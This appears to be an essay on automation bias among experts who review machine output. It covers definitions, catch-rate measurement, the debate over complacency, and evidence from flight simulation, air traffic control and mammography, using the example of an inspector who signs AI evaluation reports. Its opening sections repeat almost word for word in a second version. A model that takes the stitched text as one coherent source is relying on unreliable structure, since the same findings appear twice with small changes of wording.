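# Automation bias when experts review machine-generated findings

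## What automation bias is and how it is measured

Automation bias is the tendency of people to rely on a machine's output instead of checking for themselves, including when the machine flags nothing. Psychologists described it in airline pilots in the 1990s, and later studies found it in doctors and other professionals who use decision aids. It matters most where an institution has a machine do the first review and relies on an expert to catch the machine's mistakes. European lawmakers had this arrangement in mind when they wrote Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems and refers to automation bias, as *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) explains.

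Suppose a state has declared an AI model to an international inspecting body under an agreement. The body then ran an automated evaluation, in which software gave the model tasks, a second AI model graded its answers, and the system produced a short written report. The report places the declared model below the threshold at which the agreement would treat it as dangerous. An inspector now has to sign the report or reject it. She could read the transcript, the full record of what the tested model wrote and did, but it runs to thousands of pages and she has other reports waiting. The report may well be right. It may also be a false negative, a finding of nothing where there is something, in which case she is probably the last person in a position to notice. A false positive, an alarm where there is nothing, would start proceedings against a harmless model.

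### The terms and where they come from

Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, who studied pilots in automated cockpits, gave automation bias its usual definition in 1996. They described it as the use of automated output as a "heuristic replacement of vigilant information seeking and processing", where a heuristic is a mental shortcut. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) uses the same phrase in a study of national-security decisions. An inspector who reads the machine's report and then samples the transcript is using the report as one input among others. If she signs after reading only the report, she has substituted it for her own search and judgement, which is automation bias. The bias shows up as errors that she would not have made without the machine.

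Mosier and colleagues sorted these errors into two kinds. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) gives the example of a pilot who relies on the autopilot and does not correct a drift in altitude because no alert sounds, even though the altimeter and the flight plan clearly disagree. A commission error is accepting a wrong finding or instruction from the machine, as when a pilot shuts down a healthy engine on the advice of an automated checklist. Our inspector makes an omission error if the grading software does not flag a transcript in which the model did something alarming and she never opens it. She makes a commission error if she signs a report that says the model failed a task it completed.

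Complacency means checking an automated system less often than the situation warrants. This definition doesn't depend on the outcome, so a reviewer with a very reliable machine can be complacent for years without it leading to an error.

People can also make the opposite error and reject machine advice that is correct. In 1997, Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley described the "disuse" of automation, in which operators leave a superior system unused because they trust it less than it deserves. The newer term is algorithm aversion. Dietvorst and colleagues documented it in 2015 in people who discounted an algorithm's advice after seeing it err, even where the algorithm demonstrably outperformed human judgement. Any remedy for automation bias has to be checked for this second error, because an inspector can avoid accepting wrong reports by rejecting every report, including the correct ones.

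### The same cases, with and without the machine

To measure automation bias, a study needs an unaided baseline, which is how well the same kind of reviewer does on the same cases without the machine's output. Counting the wrong reports that inspectors have signed is not enough, because they might have got some of those cases wrong without the machine. The cases must be the same because a machine may fail on exactly the ones that people also find hard. With a baseline from easier cases, the study would attribute to the machine errors that reviewers would have made without it.

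The figure to compare is the catch rate, the share of the machine's errors that the reviewer finds and corrects. Computing it requires knowing which outputs are wrong. In daily work nobody knows this, so researchers often insert known errors, called seeded errors, among the cases and count how many the reviewers catch.

Here is an invented example. Reviewers judge 100 cases, each with two possible answers, and the machine is wrong on 10 of them.

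| Correct judgements | Reviewers alone | Machine alone | Reviewers with the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 90 cases the machine gets right | 80 | 90 | 88 |
| The 10 cases the machine gets wrong | 7 | 0 | 4 |
| All 100 cases | 87 | 90 | 92 |

Overall accuracy, shown in the bottom row, rises from 87 to 92, which may be reason enough to buy the machine. But on the ten cases where the machine is wrong and the reviewer is the only safeguard, reviewers' accuracy falls from 7 in 10 to 4 in 10, so six of the machine's errors get through. Reviewers working alone would have got three of those ten cases wrong anyway. The net harm from automation bias is therefore three cases, but a study with no unaided arm would have counted all six.

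The 88 reflects two cases in which the reviewers overruled the machine when it was right. They also caught four of its errors, so the pair got only two more cases right than the machine did alone.

Whether the trade is a good one depends on how much harm the errors do. Suppose the ten are dangerous models that the machine passed as safe, and a mistake on one of them does *k* times as much harm as a mistake on one of the other 90. The total harm is then 10 + 3*k* for reviewers alone and 2 + 6*k* for reviewers with the machine, so using the machine is worse when *k* exceeds 8/3, or about 2.7. Missing a dangerous model could easily be that much worse than a false alarm. The machine's error rate matters too. If reviewers' success rates stayed fixed on the cases the machine gets right and on those it gets wrong, the gain in overall accuracy would vanish once the machine was wrong on about 23 cases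 in 100.

Real studies come close to this design. Lyell and colleagues (2017) had 120 final-year medical students prescribe drugs in a simulated electronic system. Jovchevski and colleagues report that in simple scenarios, incorrect advice from the decision support raised omission errors by 33.3% and commission errors by 65.8% compared with no support. Rosbach and colleagues (2025) had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, both alone and with an AI system's estimate, so that each expert's answers could be compared. In 67 of 560 assisted estimates, the experts dropped their own assessment for the machine's. This improved the answer 29 times and spoiled an initially correct one 38 times, which gives an automation bias rate of about 7%. That rate is a share of all assisted estimates, including the many on which the machine gave no bad advice, so the 7%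 is a poor guide to the catch rate. A reviewer with a rate this low could still miss a large share of the machine's errors.

There is less evidence on newer AI tools, but it points the same way. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is a synthesis of research that more than 30 countries and international organisations advised on. Bengio and colleagues define automation bias as over-reliance on automated outputs while discounting contradictory information. They treat it as a risk to human autonomy and find evidence of it in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis. Its size and persistence seem to vary with the task, interface and accountability. Their main example is a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort,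 or when they viewed AI more favourably. Possible remedies include giving users accurate expectations of the system early on, since first interactions shape later behaviour, and making them think slowly before they accept its first suggestion.

According to the same chapter, clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI support had dropped by 6% three months after it was introduced. This is one study, but if the finding holds up, reviewers' unaided skill has to be measured before the machine is brought in. An institution that waits until a year afterwards will compare aided reviewers with a baseline that has already declined, and will understate the harm.

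### Is it a bias at all?

Neville Moray, an engineering psychologist, argued that it can be rational to check a reliable machine only rarely, and that an observer should infer complacency only when someone checks less often than is optimal. He also disliked the word "complacency". In a passage from 2000 quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, he and Toshiyuki Inagaki wrote that calling behaviour complacent blames the operator for missing a signal, when the fault may lie in poor system design.

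The argument is easy to put in numbers. Let *p* be the probability that a given machine finding is wrong, *d* the probability that a check would reveal the error, *L* the loss from accepting a wrong finding, and *c* the verification cost, meaning the time and effort a reviewer needs to establish whether one finding is right. A check is worth making when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

If a machine makes an error in one of every 100 findings, and a four-hour check catches 7 in 10 errors, checking saves time on average only when accepting a wrong finding would waste more than about 570 hours of work. If the machine were ten times more reliable, that threshold would rise to about 5,700 hours. Below the threshold, a reviewer who approves findings without reading them is acting sensibly, even though she catches no errors.

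The with-and-without comparison survives Moray's objection, because the extra errors it counts are real whether or not the reviewer allocated her time well. The objection does mean that a miss alone doesn't show she was careless. That defence is weaker for an inspector of dangerous models than for most people, because *L* is enormous there and a check is worthwhile even when *p* is very small. But *c* comes out of the inspector's own working day while *L* falls on everyone else, so the amount of checking that is best for her can differ greatly from the amount that is best for the institution.

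This standard is hard to apply. SKYbrary's *Complacency*, an entry in an online aviation safety reference, reports critics' argument that the optimal checking rate in supervisory work is very hard to define, which would make under-checking nearly impossible to prove. The critics add that a missed signal doesn't prove someone checked too little, because detection also depends on how far the signal stands out from the noise and how much evidence the person wants before acting. Someone may look at the right dial at the right moment and still not see the problem. On this view, complacency is a "folk model" that replaces one broad term, human error, with another and explains neither. When Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch classified accidents and incidents involving track workers back to 2005, "complacency and over familiarity" was the most common factor, in 75% of cases. A factor that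 common does little to distinguish one accident from another, and Aerossurance wonders whether investigators had used it as a convenient label.

Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, tried to supply the missing optimum. They modelled a flight simulation in which the participant handles several tasks, one of them automated, and assigned a penalty to each way of dividing attention. When they applied the model to data from earlier experiments, participants with constantly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than they could have. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, which doesn't fit the earlier conclusion that complacency explained their poor performance. Oddly, the model's best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was, a result the simple inequality above would not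 give. An optimum depends on the penalties chosen for the model, so two reasonable modellers can disagree about whether the same operator was complacent.

Some experimental designs avoid part of this problem. In a study by Skitka and colleagues (2000), the experimenters told participants that the automated aid was highly but not perfectly reliable, and that the other indicators were fully reliable. The aid's good record therefore could not justify following it against indicators a participant had read, though it could partly justify following it without checking them.

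### What is wrong with it, apart from the errors

Jovchevski and colleagues centre their account on the difference between those two participants. They call automation bias weak when a person follows the machine without consulting accessible evidence against it, and strong when the person has attended to that evidence and follows the machine anyway. Weak automation bias comes from saving mental effort, and they class it as negligence. Strong automation bias comes from too much trust and amounts to deference, because the person treats the machine's judgement as more authoritative than her own.

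Both kinds require that the operator could have found the contrary evidence with the expertise the role demands and a reasonable amount of effort. This excludes operators with impossible workloads. The exclusion is fair to them, but the inspector with thousands of pages and no time to read them might not count as biased, even though her errors would still appear in a comparison of work done with and without the automation.

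A sceptic can doubt that strong automation bias exists, because the pathologists who gave up correct estimates may have been unsure of them and deferred rationally to a system whose record they knew. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that trust is well calibrated when it matches what the system can do, regardless of the user's self-confidence. In their example, a loan officer thinks an applicant with irregular income is probably creditworthy, but he isn't confident. He knows that the scoring system learned from data with too few such applicants, yet he follows its "high risk" label because it has generally served him well. His low confidence does not excuse him, since he had a specific reason to distrust the system in this case. They also cite a trust game by Klingbeil and colleagues (2024). Among participants who had judged their partner very likely not to cooperate, 6% cooperated in the control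 group, compared with 44% when advice labelled as coming from an AI encouraged them to. The same advice from a human expert had no significant effect.

The loan officer persuades me less as a defence of the pathology figures than as an example in its own right.

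## What automation bias is and how it is measured

Automation bias is the tendency of people to rely on a machine's output, or on its failure to flag a problem, instead of checking for themselves. Psychologists described it in airline pilots in the 1990s, and later studies found it in doctors and other professionals who work with decision aids. It matters most where an institution has a machine do the first review and relies on an expert to catch its mistakes. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, now uses the term (*Automation Bias in the AI Act*, 2025).

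Suppose a state has reported an AI model to an international inspecting body under an agreement, which makes it a declared model. In the body's automated evaluation, software ran the tasks, a second AI model graded the answers, and the system produced a short written report. The report concludes that the declared model is below the threshold at which the agreement would treat it as dangerous. An inspector now has to sign the report or reject it. She could open the transcript, the full record of what the tested model wrote and did, but it runs to thousands of pages and she has other reports waiting. The report may well be right. It may also be a false negative, where the machine misses something that is there, and she is probably the last person in a position to notice. A false positive, an alarm where there is nothing, would start proceedings against a harmless model.

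### The terms and where they come from

Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, who studied pilots in automated cockpits, gave automation bias its usual definition in 1996: the use of automated output as a "heuristic replacement of vigilant information seeking and processing". *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) uses the same phrase in a study of national-security decisions. A heuristic is a mental shortcut. An inspector who reads the machine's report and then samples the transcript has used the report as one input among others. If she signs after reading only the report, she has substituted it for her own search and judgement. That substitution is automation bias, and it appears as errors she would not have made without the machine.

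Mosier and colleagues sorted these errors into two kinds. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) gives the example of a pilot relying on autopilot who does not correct a drift in altitude because no alert sounds, even though the altimeter and the flight plan disagree. A commission error is accepting a wrong finding or instruction from the machine, as when a pilot shuts down a healthy engine on the advice of an automated checklist. The inspector makes an omission error if the grading software does not flag a stretch of transcript in which the model did something alarming, and she never opens it. She makes a commission error if she signs a report that lists a task as failed when the model completed it.

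Complacency means checking an automated system less often than the situation warrants. The definition doesn't depend on the outcome, so a reviewer with a very reliable machine can be complacent for years without making an error.

People can also make the opposite error and reject machine advice that is correct. In 1997, Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley described the "disuse" of automation, in which operators leave a superior system unused because they trust it too little. A newer term is "algorithm aversion". Dietvorst and colleagues documented it in 2015 in people who discounted an algorithm's advice after seeing it err, even where the algorithm demonstrably outperformed human judgement. Anyone who designs a remedy for automation bias has to watch for this error, since an inspector who rejects every report accepts no wrong ones but also rejects the correct ones.

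### The same cases, with and without the machine

To measure automation bias, a study needs an unaided baseline, which is how well the same kind of reviewer does on the same cases without the machine's output. Counting the wrong reports that reviewers have signed is not enough, because they might have got some of those cases wrong without the machine. The cases have to be the same because a machine may fail on exactly the ones that people also find hard. If researchers took their baseline from easier cases, they would attribute to the machine errors that reviewers would have made anyway.

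The figure to compare is the catch rate, the share of the machine's errors that the reviewer finds and corrects. Computing it requires knowing which outputs are errors, which nobody knows in daily work. One method is therefore to place known errors (seeded errors) among the real cases and count how many the reviewers find and correct.

Here is an invented example. Reviewers judge 100 cases, each with two possible answers, and the machine is wrong on 10 of them.

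| Correct judgements | Reviewers alone | Machine alone | Reviewers with the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 90 cases the machine gets right | 80 | 90 | 88 |
| The 10 cases the machine gets wrong | 7 | 0 | 4 |
| All 100 cases | 87 | 90 | 92 |

Overall accuracy rises from 87 to 92 with the machine, which may justify buying it. But in the ten cases where the machine is wrong and the reviewer is the only safeguard, reviewers get four right with the machine and seven without it. Because reviewers working alone would still have got three of these cases wrong, automation bias accounts for a net three of the six errors made with the machine. Without an unaided group for comparison, researchers would have attributed all six errors to the machine.

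The 88 also reflects two cases in which the reviewers overruled the machine when it was right. They caught four of its errors, so the pair got only two more cases right than the machine did alone.

Whether the trade is a good one depends on how serious the errors are. Suppose the ten are dangerous models that the machine passed as safe, and each mistake on them counts *k* times as much as a mistake on one of the other 90. Reviewers alone then have a weighted error total of 10 + 3*k*, and reviewers with the machine have 2 + 6*k*. Using the machine is worse once *k* exceeds 8/3, or about 2.7, and missing a dangerous model could easily be that much worse than a false alarm. If the reviewers' success rates on each kind of case stayed fixed, the gain in overall accuracy would disappear once the machine was wrong on about 23 cases in 100.

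Real studies come close to this design. Lyell and colleagues (2017) had 120 final-year medical students prescribe drugs in a simulated electronic system. Jovchevski and colleagues report that in simple scenarios, incorrect advice from the decision support raised omission errors by 33.3% and commission errors by 65.8% compared with no support. Rosbach and colleagues (2025) made a finer comparison by having the same 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in a sample with and without an AI system's estimate. In 67 of 560 assisted estimates, the experts abandoned their own assessment for the AI's. This improved the answer 29 times and replaced an initially correct answer with a wrong one 38 times, so the rate of automation bias was about 7%. That rate is a share of all assisted estimates, including those where the AI's advice was good, so it doesn't show what share of the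 AI's errors the experts caught. Reviewers can have a rate this low and still miss a large part of the machine's errors.

Evidence on newer AI tools is consistent with this. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research synthesis with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, defines automation bias as over-reliance on automated outputs while discounting contradictory information. It treats the bias as a risk to human autonomy and finds evidence of it in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, though its size and persistence appear to vary by task, interface and accountability. In the report's main example, a randomised experiment, 2,784 people did an annotation task with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort or when they viewed AI more favourably.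 As possible remedies, the report mentions helping users form accurate expectations of the system, since early interactions shape later behaviour, and making them think slowly and deliberately so that they don't anchor on its first suggestion.

Bengio and colleagues also cite a study in which clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI had dropped by 6% three months after AI support was introduced. If this one study's finding holds up, an institution has to measure its reviewers' unaided skill before it introduces the machine. Otherwise, if it measures that skill a year later, it will compare the aided reviewers with a baseline that has already fallen, and will understate the harm.

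### Is it a bias at all?

Neville Moray, an engineering psychologist, argued that it can be rational to check a reliable machine only rarely, and that an observer may infer complacency only when someone checks less often than the optimal rate. In a passage from 2000 quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki wrote that calling behaviour complacent blames the operator for missing a signal, when the fault may lie in poor system design.

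The argument is easy to put in numbers. Let *p* be the probability that a given machine finding is wrong, *d* the probability that a check would reveal the error, *L* the loss from accepting a wrong finding, and *c* the verification cost, meaning the time and effort a reviewer needs to establish whether one finding is right. A check is worth making when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

If a machine is wrong in 1 of every 100 findings, and a check takes four hours and catches 7 in 10 errors, checking is worthwhile only when accepting a wrong finding would do more harm than losing about 570 hours of work. If the machine were ten times more reliable, that threshold would rise to about 5,700 hours. Below the threshold, a reviewer who approves findings without reading them is acting sensibly, even though she catches no errors.

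Moray's objection doesn't undermine the with-and-without comparison, because the extra errors it counts are real whether or not the reviewer allocated her time well. The objection does show that missing an error doesn't prove she was careless. That defence is weaker for an inspector of dangerous models than for most people, because the loss *L* is so large that a check is worthwhile even when *p* is very small. However, the inspector spends *c* out of her own working day while *L* falls mostly on other people, so the amount of checking that is best for her can differ greatly from what is best for the institution.

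The standard is hard to apply. SKYbrary's *Complacency*, an entry in an aviation-safety reference, reports critics' argument that the optimal checking rate in supervisory work is very hard to define, which makes under-checking close to impossible to prove. The critics add that a missed signal does not show whether the person was checking enough. Detection depends on how far the signal stands out from the noise and how much evidence the person wants before acting, and someone may look at the right dial at the right moment and still not see the problem. On this view, complacency is a folk model that replaces one broad term, human error, with another and explains neither. When Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch classified accidents and incidents involving track workers back to 2005, "complacency and over familiarity" was the most common factor, in 75% of cases. Aerossurance raises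 the possibility that it served as a convenient label, and a factor found in three quarters of cases does little to distinguish one from another.

Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, tried to supply the missing optimum. They modelled a flight simulation in which the participant handles several tasks, one of them automated, and assigned a penalty to each way of dividing attention. Applied to data from earlier experiments, the model showed that participants with constant, highly reliable automation did monitor in a way that incurred a higher penalty. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, which doesn't fit the conclusion that complacency explained their poor performance. Surprisingly, the model's best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was, a result the simple inequality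 above would not give. An optimum depends on the penalties the modeller chooses, so two reasonable modellers could reach opposite verdicts on the same operator.

Some experimental designs can partly distinguish automation bias from reasonable reliance on a good aid. Skitka and colleagues (2000) told participants that the automated aid was highly but not perfectly reliable, and that the other indicators were fully reliable. The aid's good record therefore couldn't justify following it over contrary indicators that a participant had read, though it could partly justify following the aid without checking them.

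### What is wrong with it, apart from the errors

Jovchevski and colleagues also base their main distinction on whether the person looked at the evidence. In weak automation bias, the person follows the machine without consulting accessible evidence against it, while in strong automation bias, the person has attended to that evidence and follows the machine anyway. They attribute the weak form to saving mental effort and class it as negligence. They attribute the strong form to too much trust and class it as deference, because the person treats the machine's judgement as more authoritative than her own.

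Both kinds require that the operator could have found the contrary evidence with the expertise the role demands and reasonable effort. This excludes operators with impossible workloads, which is fair to them. But it also means that the inspector with thousands of pages and no time to read them might not count as biased, even though her errors would still appear in a with-and-without comparison.

Jovchevski and colleagues defend the existence of strong automation bias against the objection that the pathologists who gave up correct estimates may have been unsure of them and deferred rationally, knowing the system's record. They reply that trust is well calibrated when it matches what the system can actually do, regardless of the user's self-confidence. In their example, a loan officer thinks an applicant with irregular income is probably creditworthy, but isn't confident. He knows that the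 scoring system learned from data with too few such applicants, yet he follows its "high risk" label because the system has generally worked well for him. They also cite a trust game by Klingbeil and colleagues (2024). Among participants who had judged their partner very likely not to cooperate, 6% cooperated in the control group and 44% did so when advice labelled as coming from an AI encouraged it. Advice labelled as an expert's had no significant effect.

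The loan officer is a convincing case because he had a specific reason to distrust the system before he knew the outcome. The pathology figures are weaker support because they depend on judging deference by whether the final answer was right, which the pathologist didn't know when she deferred. Critics of "complacency" object to this use of hindsight. A fairer test would be whether deferring in cases of that type helps on average. With 29 answers improved and 38 spoiled, it seems that it didn't, though not by a wide margin.

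Jovchevski and colleagues first argue that strong automation bias is wrong because it compromises the reviewer's autonomy. For example, a radiologist might see a lung nodule with irregular edges in a patient who has smoked for years, judge that it is probably not benign, and still discharge the patient because the system labelled it benign. He would be acting against his own belief. Jovchevski and colleagues concede that this argument covers only reviewers who are confident in their own judgement. For unsure reviewers, they argue that someone whose trust never drops, however often the system proves wrong, is no longer properly exercising the capacity to revise a belief.

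The second charge from Jovchevski and colleagues concerns the reviewer's duty, and it applies more directly to inspectors. Institutions keep a person involved in a grave decision so that someone will answer for it with reasons about the case at hand. A reviewer who saw the contrary evidence and can say only that the system has usually been right has not done that job, because that reason is about the system rather than the case. Jovchevski and colleagues call the resulting error morally more troubling than the same error by a machine with full authority to decide. They accept that deferring may be rational where a system reliably and significantly outperforms people on a task that people cannot verify, or could verify only in an unreasonably long time. Human intervention may even do harm in such cases.

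Not all deference comes from bias. In a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many preferred to use risk-assessment tools because the tools lowered the personal and professional risk of a decision, even though they did not think the tools especially reliable. An inspecting body could produce the same behaviour by requiring inspectors to write a long justification whenever they reject a report, but not when they sign one. Inspectors might then sign reports they doubted, and training them to trust the machine less would not change that.

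## Missing problems that the machine did not flag

In an omission error, an inspector misses a problem because the machine did not flag it and she did not look for herself. Unlike an inspector who signs a report she doubts, she often never notices a reason for doubt. Most of the evidence on these errors comes from simulated flying, air traffic control and breast screening, and nuclear-safeguards researchers have since studied them in image search.

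### From silence to a missed problem

An omission error starts with an inference that is usually sound. A machine that flags only problems gives the same output, nothing, when all is well and when it has missed something. Suppose 1 case in 100 contains a problem, and the machine flags 90% of the problems and, wrongly, 10% of the harmless cases. Among the cases it leaves unflagged, the share with a problem is

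(0.01 × 0.10) / (0.01 × 0.10 + 0.99 × 0.90) ≈ 0.0011,

or about 1 in 900. The silence has cut the risk roughly ninefold, so the reviewer is right to feel reassured. But the remaining case in 900 is the one her review exists to catch.

A reviewer reassured by the absence of a flag turns to other work, such as flying the aircraft or reading the next file. She may never open the raw evidence, or may stop searching it early. She may look straight at the problem without taking it in. Or she may notice something odd and decide that it can't matter because the machine would have flagged it. A rule requiring her to open every file would help only if she had been leaving files unopened.

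### Student pilots with and without an aid

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick ran the experiment that best isolates the error. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes it in detail. Eighty undergraduates each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes on a desktop computer. They used a joystick to keep a symbol aligned with a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone, press a different button when three gauges did so together, and report each waypoint as they passed it on a map. The eight flights included 100 of these events. An ignored gauge returned to normal after ten seconds.

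Half the students had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. The other half did the same tasks without it. The students with the aid knew that it could err and that the gauges and map could not. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong directive on another six.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, and students without it missed 0.18. The aided group therefore noticed 59% of these events and the unaided group 97%. (The report's discussion gives 65% for the aided group, which doesn't match its means.) Pressing the wrong button still counted as noticing, so a miss means the student did nothing.

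The aid still improved performance overall. Students with it responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events, against 83.68 for those without. On the 88 events where the aid was right, the scores were 83.03 with it and 71.85 without. On the 12 where it failed, the scores were 5.64 and 11.83, by subtraction. Students with the aid therefore gave about 11 more correct responses when it was right and about 6 fewer when it failed. By the weighting used in the previous section, they would have been better off without it if an error on those 12 events mattered more than about 1.8 times as much as an error elsewhere. That figure is rough because the unannounced events were scored leniently. Much of the loss came from the aid's six wrong directives, of which students followed 3.92 on average.

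Skitka found no sign that the aid freed the students to concentrate on the joystick. Tracking was not significantly better with the aid, and both groups rated the session equally difficult and reported equal effort. People can therefore stop watching for a problem without doing anything else better. In this study, reading the aid's messages may have used up whatever attention the aid saved.

The students underestimated the aid. They guessed on average that it announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%, yet they still missed four in ten of the events it failed to announce. Students who agreed more strongly that the aid had let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and waypoints tended to miss more events (a correlation of 0.44). They answered after the flights, so some may have been explaining their performance to themselves. But the result suggests that telling reviewers a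 machine's true error rate will not be enough if they think that watching for problems has become the machine's job.

### Looking less, and looking without seeing

The students were working for course credit after ten minutes of practice, so inexperience or low stakes could explain their misses. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, tested experienced, fully qualified air traffic controllers in a simulation of "free flight", a proposed system in which pilots share responsibility for keeping aircraft apart. An automated aid warned the controllers of conflicts, meaning pairs of aircraft on course to come too close to each other.

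The aid helped the controllers while it worked. When it failed to flag a conflict, they were more likely to miss it than when they worked without the aid. Metzger and Parasuraman recorded eye movements, and the controllers who missed the conflict had looked at the radar display less often than those who caught it. This is fairly direct evidence that people with an aid search the raw data less, though it rests on a rare failure and on a comparison between controllers who may have differed in other ways.

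Neglected displays don't fully explain why people miss an automated system's failures. In a 1997 flight simulation by Duley and colleagues, participants steered by hand while an automated system monitored the engine gauges. The gauges were normally in another part of the screen, but the researchers laid them over the steering display, so that anyone who was steering was also looking towards the gauges. Participants still missed the automation's failures because they weren't monitoring the gauges in front of them.

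This limits what an institution can learn from records of its reviewers' behaviour. A log might show that an inspector opened every page of a transcript and spent a minute on each, but she could still have failed to take in the passage that mattered.

### Cancers that the software left unmarked

Breast screening provides better evidence on experts because later biopsies show which cases the machine got wrong. Computer-aided detection software marks suspicious areas on a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, so that the reader looks at them again. In a British trial, 50 readers judged 180 cases with and without one such tool. The trial found no significant effect on how many cancers they caught or how many healthy women they recalled for further tests.

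The trial contained only about 16 cancers that the software had missed, so Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) assembled a harder set of 60 cases for *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*. Thirty were cancers, and the software had missed 20 of them, either by placing no marks or by marking only the wrong areas. Twenty readers from the trial judged the cases with the software's output. These readers did so badly that the researchers gave the same cases to 19 other readers without the output, to check whether the cancers were simply too hard to see.

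| Share of decisions that were correct | With the software's output | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cancers marked in the right place | 81% | 90% |
| 11 cancers marked only in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| 9 cancers with no marks | 21% | 46% |
| 12 healthy cases with marks | 92% | 87% |
| 18 healthy cases with no marks | 94% | 88% |

Readers caught 46% of the unmarked cancers without the software and 21% with it. After Alberdi and colleagues excluded six cancers that were probably invisible on any mammogram, the rates were 54% without the software and 33% with it.

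The two groups were different people, and the researchers could not assign them at random. The group with the software had more radiologists (12 of 20, against 6 of 19), which should have helped it if anything. A more serious problem is that this group recalled fewer women in every row of the table, including those whose cancers the software had marked correctly, so these readers may have wanted stronger evidence before recalling anyone. The gap on correctly marked cancers was 9 points and not statistically significant. Even if all of it reflects a general difference between the groups, that leaves about 16 of the 25 points on unmarked cancers unexplained.

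The readers had some reason to feel reassured when the software marked nothing. In each 60-case set of the earlier trial, only one or two of the unmarked cases were cancers, while 6 to 11 were healthy. In the new set, 9 of the 27 unmarked cases were cancers, and the researchers had deliberately disguised the change. Ten readers returned a questionnaire. Four thought the software had missed the same proportion of cancers as before, and five found its marks more useful this time because fewer were distracting. The readers were following a rule that had worked with a better machine, and they did not notice that it had stopped working. The same could happen after an ordinary software update. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes an editorial in which Paola Clauser, for that reason, advises each hospital to test its AI system regularly on a separate set of cases.

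Alberdi and colleagues propose two explanations for the misses. Readers may have cut their search short when they saw no marks, or they may have found something ambiguous and taken the missing mark as a sign that it was harmless, thus using a detection tool for diagnosis. Readers had instructions to read the films in the normal way before looking at the software's output. If they did so, they had already searched each image before learning that it had no marks, which makes the second explanation more likely. If that explanation is right, reading the evidence first does not fully protect a reviewer, because she can still dismiss what she found after seeing the output.

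### The same readers, feature by feature

*CAD in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2008) offers a stronger comparison because it uses the same people in both conditions. It analyses 2,889 reading reports on cancer cases from the original trial, in which every reader saw every case with and without the software, to find which spots readers marked and how suspicious they thought each one was. On the less obvious cancers, readers with the software marked correctly prompted cancer features 1.6 percentage points more often, and those without a correct prompt 4.7 points less often. These effects were hidden in the trial's average because they largely cancelled out.

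The fall of 4.7 points in the 2008 analysis is far smaller than the 25 points in the 2004 study. The 2008 figure is for single features, while the 2004 figure is for whole decisions, and the 2004 set had an unusually high share of cancers that the software had missed. The 2008 analysis is the safer guide to the effect of that software on a more typical mix of cases because it compares readers with themselves.

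False prompts did less damage than one might expect from their number. Readers marked a harmless area 12.3 points more often when the software had prompted it, but the share they judged suspicious rose by only 4.9 points, so much of the time they looked at the area and dismissed it. A false prompt gives the reader a specific area to examine, which she doesn't have when the software misses a cancer. Dratsch and colleagues found in 2023 that readers are less able to dismiss a machine's finding when it comes as a specific diagnosis.

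The feature-level data also showed that readers sometimes reached the correct verdict on the wrong evidence. In about 13.5% of the decisions to recall a woman with one of the less obvious cancers, the reader had marked something other than the cancer. The rate was the same with and without the software. A study that counts only final verdicts would record these cancers as detected. An inspecting body would make the same mistake if it counted an inspector as right for rejecting a bad report over a harmless passage.

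### Eye tracking with a current AI system

Older detection software placed about two marks on every case, most of them false, and readers learned to discount them. Modern systems are more accurate, so the older results may not apply to them. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tested ten readers from the British screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, on a commercial AI system. Each reader judged 60 mammograms without AI and the same 60 with it six weeks later, while cameras recorded their eye movements. The set included 14 cancers that the AI had missed.

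On those 14 cancers, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. The typical reader found about ten of the 14 alone and five or six with the AI's help. The 71% is a proper baseline because the same readers reviewed the same cancers unaided in the first round. Remembering cases from that round should have helped them in the second, so the order of the rounds is unlikely to explain the fall.

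On the missed cancers, the readers also fixated (paused their eyes on one spot) less often, 0.44 times per second with AI and 0.47 without. According to Hall's account, Taib and colleagues conclude that reduced search effort left cancers undetected. That may be part of the explanation, but the rate of fixations fell by only about 6% while sensitivity fell by almost half. Unless the lost fixations would have landed on the cancers, most of the drop in sensitivity must have come from readers looking at a cancer and either not recognising it or deciding it was harmless.

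The readers also reviewed 14 healthy cases that the AI had wrongly flagged, and correctly cleared 39% of them with AI and 21% without it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* includes one of these cases, in which the AI gave its prompts low suspicion scores of 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers marked something for recall when they worked alone, and two did with the AI. A low score, it seems, can reassure a reader much as a blank image does. As in the 2004 study, part of the fall in sensitivity may therefore reflect a general reluctance to recall when the machine reports little or no suspicion.

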